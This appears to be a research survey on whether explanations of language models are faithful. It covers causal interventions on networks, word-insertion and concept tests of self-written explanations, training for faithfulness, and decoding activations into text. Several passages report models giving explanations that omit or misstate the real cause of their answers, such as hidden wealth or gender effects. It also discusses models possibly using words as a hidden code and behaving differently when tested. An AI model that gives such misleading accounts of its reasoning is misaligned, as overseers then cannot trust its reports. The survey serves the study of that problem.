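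For this question, their objection seems weak. The input and the parameters determine every value inside the network, except any random numbers the program uses to choose a token. A researcher who has the input and parameters can reuse those numbers, so she has no unrecorded factors to infer. She can then run the remaining layers to get the result. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point when they call neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems". Mueller uses "counterfactual" for any value that a component wouldn't naturally take on a given input, and in that sense he is right that counterfactuals are easy to obtain.

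But people usually want to know things like whether the model would have said "Rome" if it had represented the landmark as being in Italy. The values from the Colosseum prompt may differ from the original ones in the city, the country, the age of the building and much else. If the output changes to "Rome", we know what the edit did, but not which of these differences was responsible. To find out, a researcher needs texts in which one of them changes while the others stay the same, which is the kind of controlled supervision Joshi and colleagues have in mind. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the data can't show which of them a direction in the network represents. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same and can be distinguished only with a magnet, because one is magnetised and the other isn't.

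Mueller accepts much of this. He concedes that researchers often can't interpret the components they edit, and that when a proposed algorithm fails a swapping test, the score doesn't show what was wrong with it. He also recommends separate test sets that differ from the original data in controlled ways. The two papers mostly answer different questions, one about what the model outputs after a specified edit and the other about what the edited components mean.

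A smaller disagreement concerns necessity, the claim that an output would have been different without certain neurons. This claim is incomplete until researchers say what replaces the neurons' values. In one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs. Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers must specify what changes and what stays fixed, but once they have, they can check the claim by running the network.

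### One explanation or several

The results from small networks are mainly evidence against requiring a single explanation. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, it is true of both that they are sufficient. The same algorithm can also pass a causal test in two places when one layer computes a value and the next copies it. These explanations conflict only if each is presented as the only one. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

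Some people need to know about more than one sufficient circuit. For example, a developer who wants to remove a behaviour has to disable every circuit that could produce it. She needs a longer explanation that covers the alternatives, or a test of necessity, and both are still causal.

The theorem about unrestricted maps counts against some causal definitions. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the computation. If "correct" means only that some alignment map gives perfect swap accuracy, every algorithm with the right outputs is faithful, and swapping rules out only what we could already rule out by comparing outputs. The definition needs to restrict the map, and that restriction has to come from evidence or assumptions about how networks store information.

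Giving up the causal requirement would not solve this problem. An algorithm with perfect swap accuracy on all pairs of inputs must also match the network's ordinary outputs, because swapping a value with itself changes nothing. Every algorithm that passes the swapping test therefore also passes a test that only compares outputs, and usually other algorithms pass that test too. When the map is restricted, the swapping test can rule out an algorithm that computes the right answers in the wrong way. Researchers who report a swap accuracy should therefore also report which maps they allowed and which inputs they tried.

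## Whether explanations that models write must meet the same standard

A written explanation can contain much more information than a heatmap. For example, a model that labels a restaurant review negative can write that the rude waiter outweighed the good food. This sentence names two factors and describes how the model weighed them. It may be true, or the model may have written it only because people often write such sentences. Researchers have to decide which claims in a written explanation must be right before they call it faithful.

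### Naming the causes and being one

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two requirements that earlier work had treated as one. Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the explanation names the factors that affected the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning.

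Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of the triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and it writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm before answering 30 cm. If a researcher changes the 13 to 15 and the model then answers 32 cm, the answer depended on the written step. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, because editing it can't change the answer. It can still be explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer.

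The two names are a little misleading, because a statement of what influenced the answer is also a causal claim. That claim is about the effect of the input, while causal faithfulness is about the effect of the explanation itself.

Causal faithfulness doesn't guarantee that an explanation gives the right reasons. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because she is a woman, but first writes that she lacks experience and then bases its decision on that sentence. Editing the sentence would change the decision, but readers wouldn't learn that gender played a role. Siegel and colleagues add that a model could come to use words differently from people, by drift or as a hidden code. They also expect better models to solve more tasks without written steps, so the answer might not depend on the steps a model does write. They conclude that researchers should measure the two properties separately.

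### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, test whether a model's explanations are faithful by finding a word that changes its answer when inserted, then checking whether the new explanation mentions that word. In one example, the model is told that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers that the statement may or may not be true, because not all men are tall. When they insert "blue" before "suit", the model answers that the statement is false and explains that "A man is not a tall person", without mentioning "blue".

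One study tested four versions of T5-base, a small model, by adding words to the input, some chosen by a trained editing program and others at random. For 31% to 37% of sentence pairs, depending on the version, it found a word that changed the answer but was missing from the explanation. On two common-sense tasks, the range was 43% to 59%. A longer search could have found more such words, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful.

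The test can also fail a good explanation. "His suit is black" would tell a reader why the statement about a blue suit is false, but it doesn't contain "blue". Another problem, which Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge, is that an inserted word might change the answer by shifting the model's focus to other words. They assume that such cases are rare and the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway.

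The other test checks whether the reasons in an explanation are sufficient, by turning them into a new input and seeing whether the model gives the same answer. One model answered that it was unclear whether some people were having a chat before work, and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when it received only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. On a task about which of two sentences violates common sense, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test.

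An explanation that repeats the whole input would pass the insertion test every time, because it would always contain the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues therefore also check whether explanations leave out words that made little difference. They measure the effect of an insertion by the shift in the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all answers)

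In one example, four horses pull a carriage and the statement to judge is that they are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "may or may not be true" from 0.750 to 0.049 and raised that of "false" from 0.236 to 0.944, a shift of about 0.70. The model's explanation mentioned the inserted word ("The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny"). The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

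The table gives results for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, which wrote its explanation either after or before its answer. Omissions are the percentage of answer-changing words that the explanation did not mention.

| Task | Omissions, answer first | Omissions, explanation first | Correlation, answer first | Correlation, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 29.3 | 37.2 | 0.411 | 0.304 |
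| Common-sense questions | 24.1 | 28.8 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Sentences that violate common sense | 70.0 | 69.2 | 0.172 | 0.238 |

The common-sense questions had the fewest omissions but the lowest correlations, because the explanations repeated much of the question whether or not it affected the answer. Writing the explanation before the answer didn't reliably improve either score, so an explanation that can influence the answer isn't necessarily more likely to mention what influenced it.

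This correlation holds explanations to a necessity standard. Suppose inserting "moving" into a review that already contains "brilliant" raises the probability of "positive" only from 0.95 to 0.97. If the model explains that the reviewer found the film brilliant and moving, mentioning "moving" counts against the explanation, although that word alone would have been enough for the model to predict "positive".

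*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models scored better on every measure, but explanations from the largest still had striking omissions. One text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the text left this open. When the building became a "greyish building", it gave a probability of 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors, and its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground. Its explanation before the change had also mentioned the sweeping, so the sweeping can't explain why the answer changed.

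The 2025 paper also introduced a simpler score, phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. The score depends on what share of the inserted words are influential. If explanations mention 80% of influential words and 20% of the others, the score is 0.60 when half of the inserted words are influential, but 0.41 when a tenth are. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

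In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank object that tests of this kind measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because the tests don't examine the model's internals. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing a word changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. Their reply is right about explanations that cite words. But if a model writes that it compared two dates and then subtracted one from the other, changing the dates can show that they mattered, but not that the model took those steps.

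### Comparing stated and actual effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test concepts instead of single words. For each concept in a question, such as the applicants' ages, they define two quantities:

causal effect = average, over the alternative values of the concept, of D(new answers ‖ original answers)

implied effect = average, over all values of the concept, of the probability that the explanation cites it as an influence

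D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel out as they can in an average causal effect. The faithfulness of a model's explanations for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across the question's concepts.

GPT-4o listed the concepts and rewrote the questions, changing or removing one concept. Matton and colleagues then collected 50 responses to each version. They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and pooled information across questions to make the estimates more stable. The table gives the overall scores with 90% credible intervals.

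| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, and all three models are now old. The individual cases are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent.

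| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: implied | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth, the detail that most affected its answers. They always cited what the men were doing instead, which had little effect. The correlation between GPT-4o's two columns is −0.50, or −0.34 after pooling. Both models nearly always answered that the question couldn't be settled, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth evidently made the models more cautious, probably because of safety training.

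GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question although it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. So a good correlation can hide the omission that a reader would most want to know about. The models wrote their reasoning before answering, so this is also evidence that reasoning written before an answer can leave out an important cause of it.

### Judging an explanation by what it lets people predict

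*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids asking which factors an explanation mentions. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer to it and a similar question. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

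If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a real record, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the records in a pair differed in at most two features. The paper argues that earlier tests used unnatural insertions, or changed only one concept at a time and so missed how concepts interact. Averaged over five predictors, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for predicting diabetes.

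Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The explanation fails both the predictive criterion and a causal test, since only the pedestrians' genders had changed.

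The criterion is counterfactual because the predictor must work out what the model would have answered in a slightly different case. An explanation can meet it without describing the model's mechanism correctly. For example, a reader can predict every output of a sorting program from an explanation that describes the wrong sorting algorithm.

An explanation can even meet the predictive criterion while naming a factor that had no effect. The invented restaurant classifier responds only to food, but its explanations might cite the service. Of the reviews that praise the service, 90% also praise the food, and of those that criticise it, 80% don't praise the food. If half of the reviews praise the service, a reader who trusts the explanations will predict 85% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common output. The normalized gain is therefore 0.30/0.45, or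 67%. Such misleading explanations are less likely to pass if researchers use pairs of records that differ in only one or two features, because food and service then often change separately. The more carefully researchers separate the factors, the closer the predictive criterion comes to a causal standard. With ordinary, unmatched data, it may be neither causal nor a reliable guide to what would happen under an intervention.

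An accurate explanation can also fail to help us predict a model's other answers. Suppose a model correctly explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, we also need to know what it believes about dollar bills. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this example to argue that the question we predict should be similar to the one the explanation was written for.

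The paper's best evidence that explanations reflect something about the model's own process comes from an experiment that replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the replacement explanations still provided most of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the first model's computation. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the process behind the answer.

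*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing ways of evaluating faithfulness, including this one, don't suit explanations that models write about themselves. One problem it raises is that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. If so, the explained answer may differ from the one the model would have given without the request.

### Training models to name what changed their answers

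Once researchers can score explanations, they can also train models to get better scores. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used the insertion test as a reward. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that he wanted to be helpful. After someone inserts "secretly", it answers that he wanted to take the credit. The model then writes an explanation, and the reward is

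reward = 1 if (the explanation mentions the inserted word) = (the word changed the answer), and 0 otherwise

A model that mentioned every inserted word would be rewarded only half the time, because half of the inserted words in the training data changed the answer. The model always gave its explanation after its answer, so the training targeted only explanatory faithfulness.

Two models with 8 billion parameters scored near zero on the phi-CCT test before they were trained on inserted words. After training, Llama 3.1 reached 0.536 and Qwen3 reached 0.404. Cheah and colleagues also tried teaching the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well but still didn't mention the word when they explained themselves, so detecting an influence is evidently a different skill from disclosing it.

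The models' improvement was mostly limited to the kind of cue they had trained on. Llama 3.1, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.178 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen3 showed no such transfer, and neither did models trained on the hints and tested on words. The gains may also be overstated, because Cheah and colleagues labelled the words as influential or not before training, and the models' answers may have shifted towards those labels. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted word.

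Developers could instead reward explanations that help predict a model's answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simulator that reads a model's explanation and predicts its answer to a changed question. The simulator is instructed not to assume that the model will be right.

The choice of definition matters more in training than in evaluation, because a model learns to satisfy whichever test is used as the reward. Rewarding a model for mentioning influential words does not train it to describe its intermediate steps correctly. Rewarding explanations that help predict the model's behaviour encourages useful generalisations, but these may not be true statements about causes.

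### Texts decoded from a model's internal values

Another kind of written explanation describes a model's internal values directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation (the list of internal values at one layer and position) into English text. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

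error = average of ‖original activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation among activations. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". But according to the technical paper, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and the texts sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the input.

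Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the activation. They imagine a text that first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may work from the first part alone. In that case, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not lower the score much. They grant that such a change can affect the reconstruction, but point out that the score would measure the distance between two lists of numbers, not the truth of the claim.

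This kind of sufficiency differs from that of anchors and rationales, which are words meant to guarantee the model's output. A decoded text only has to let the reconstructor recover an internal state. Similarly, we can calculate the flagpole's height from its shadow, even though the shadow doesn't explain the height.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the argument on one released pair of models, using the reconstructor to rate which of two texts fitted an activation better. It rated the verbalizer's own text above texts about other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the other text was the same except for one false claim, it rated the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. He treated the verbalizer's own texts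 as true and tested only claims about the conversation, which people can check by reading it. He didn't test claims about what the model was planning or why, which are the claims that matter most for oversight.

Interventions can provide the missing evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the decoded text suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the decoded text to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of test, but they note that the support for the claim about the rhyme comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score.

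They are less satisfied with the evidence about whether models know they are being tested. The decoded texts mention testing more often when the input is a test, and less often when researchers make the input more realistic. This shows that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might be a belief about being tested, or it might only reflect how artificial the prompt looks.

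Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of a text that identifies a state separately from the part that describes what the state does. To check a description, a researcher would edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the description. If it does, she can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's internal values and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld would label a description a hypothesis until it passes, which holds it to the same causal standard as a claim about a neuron or an attention head.
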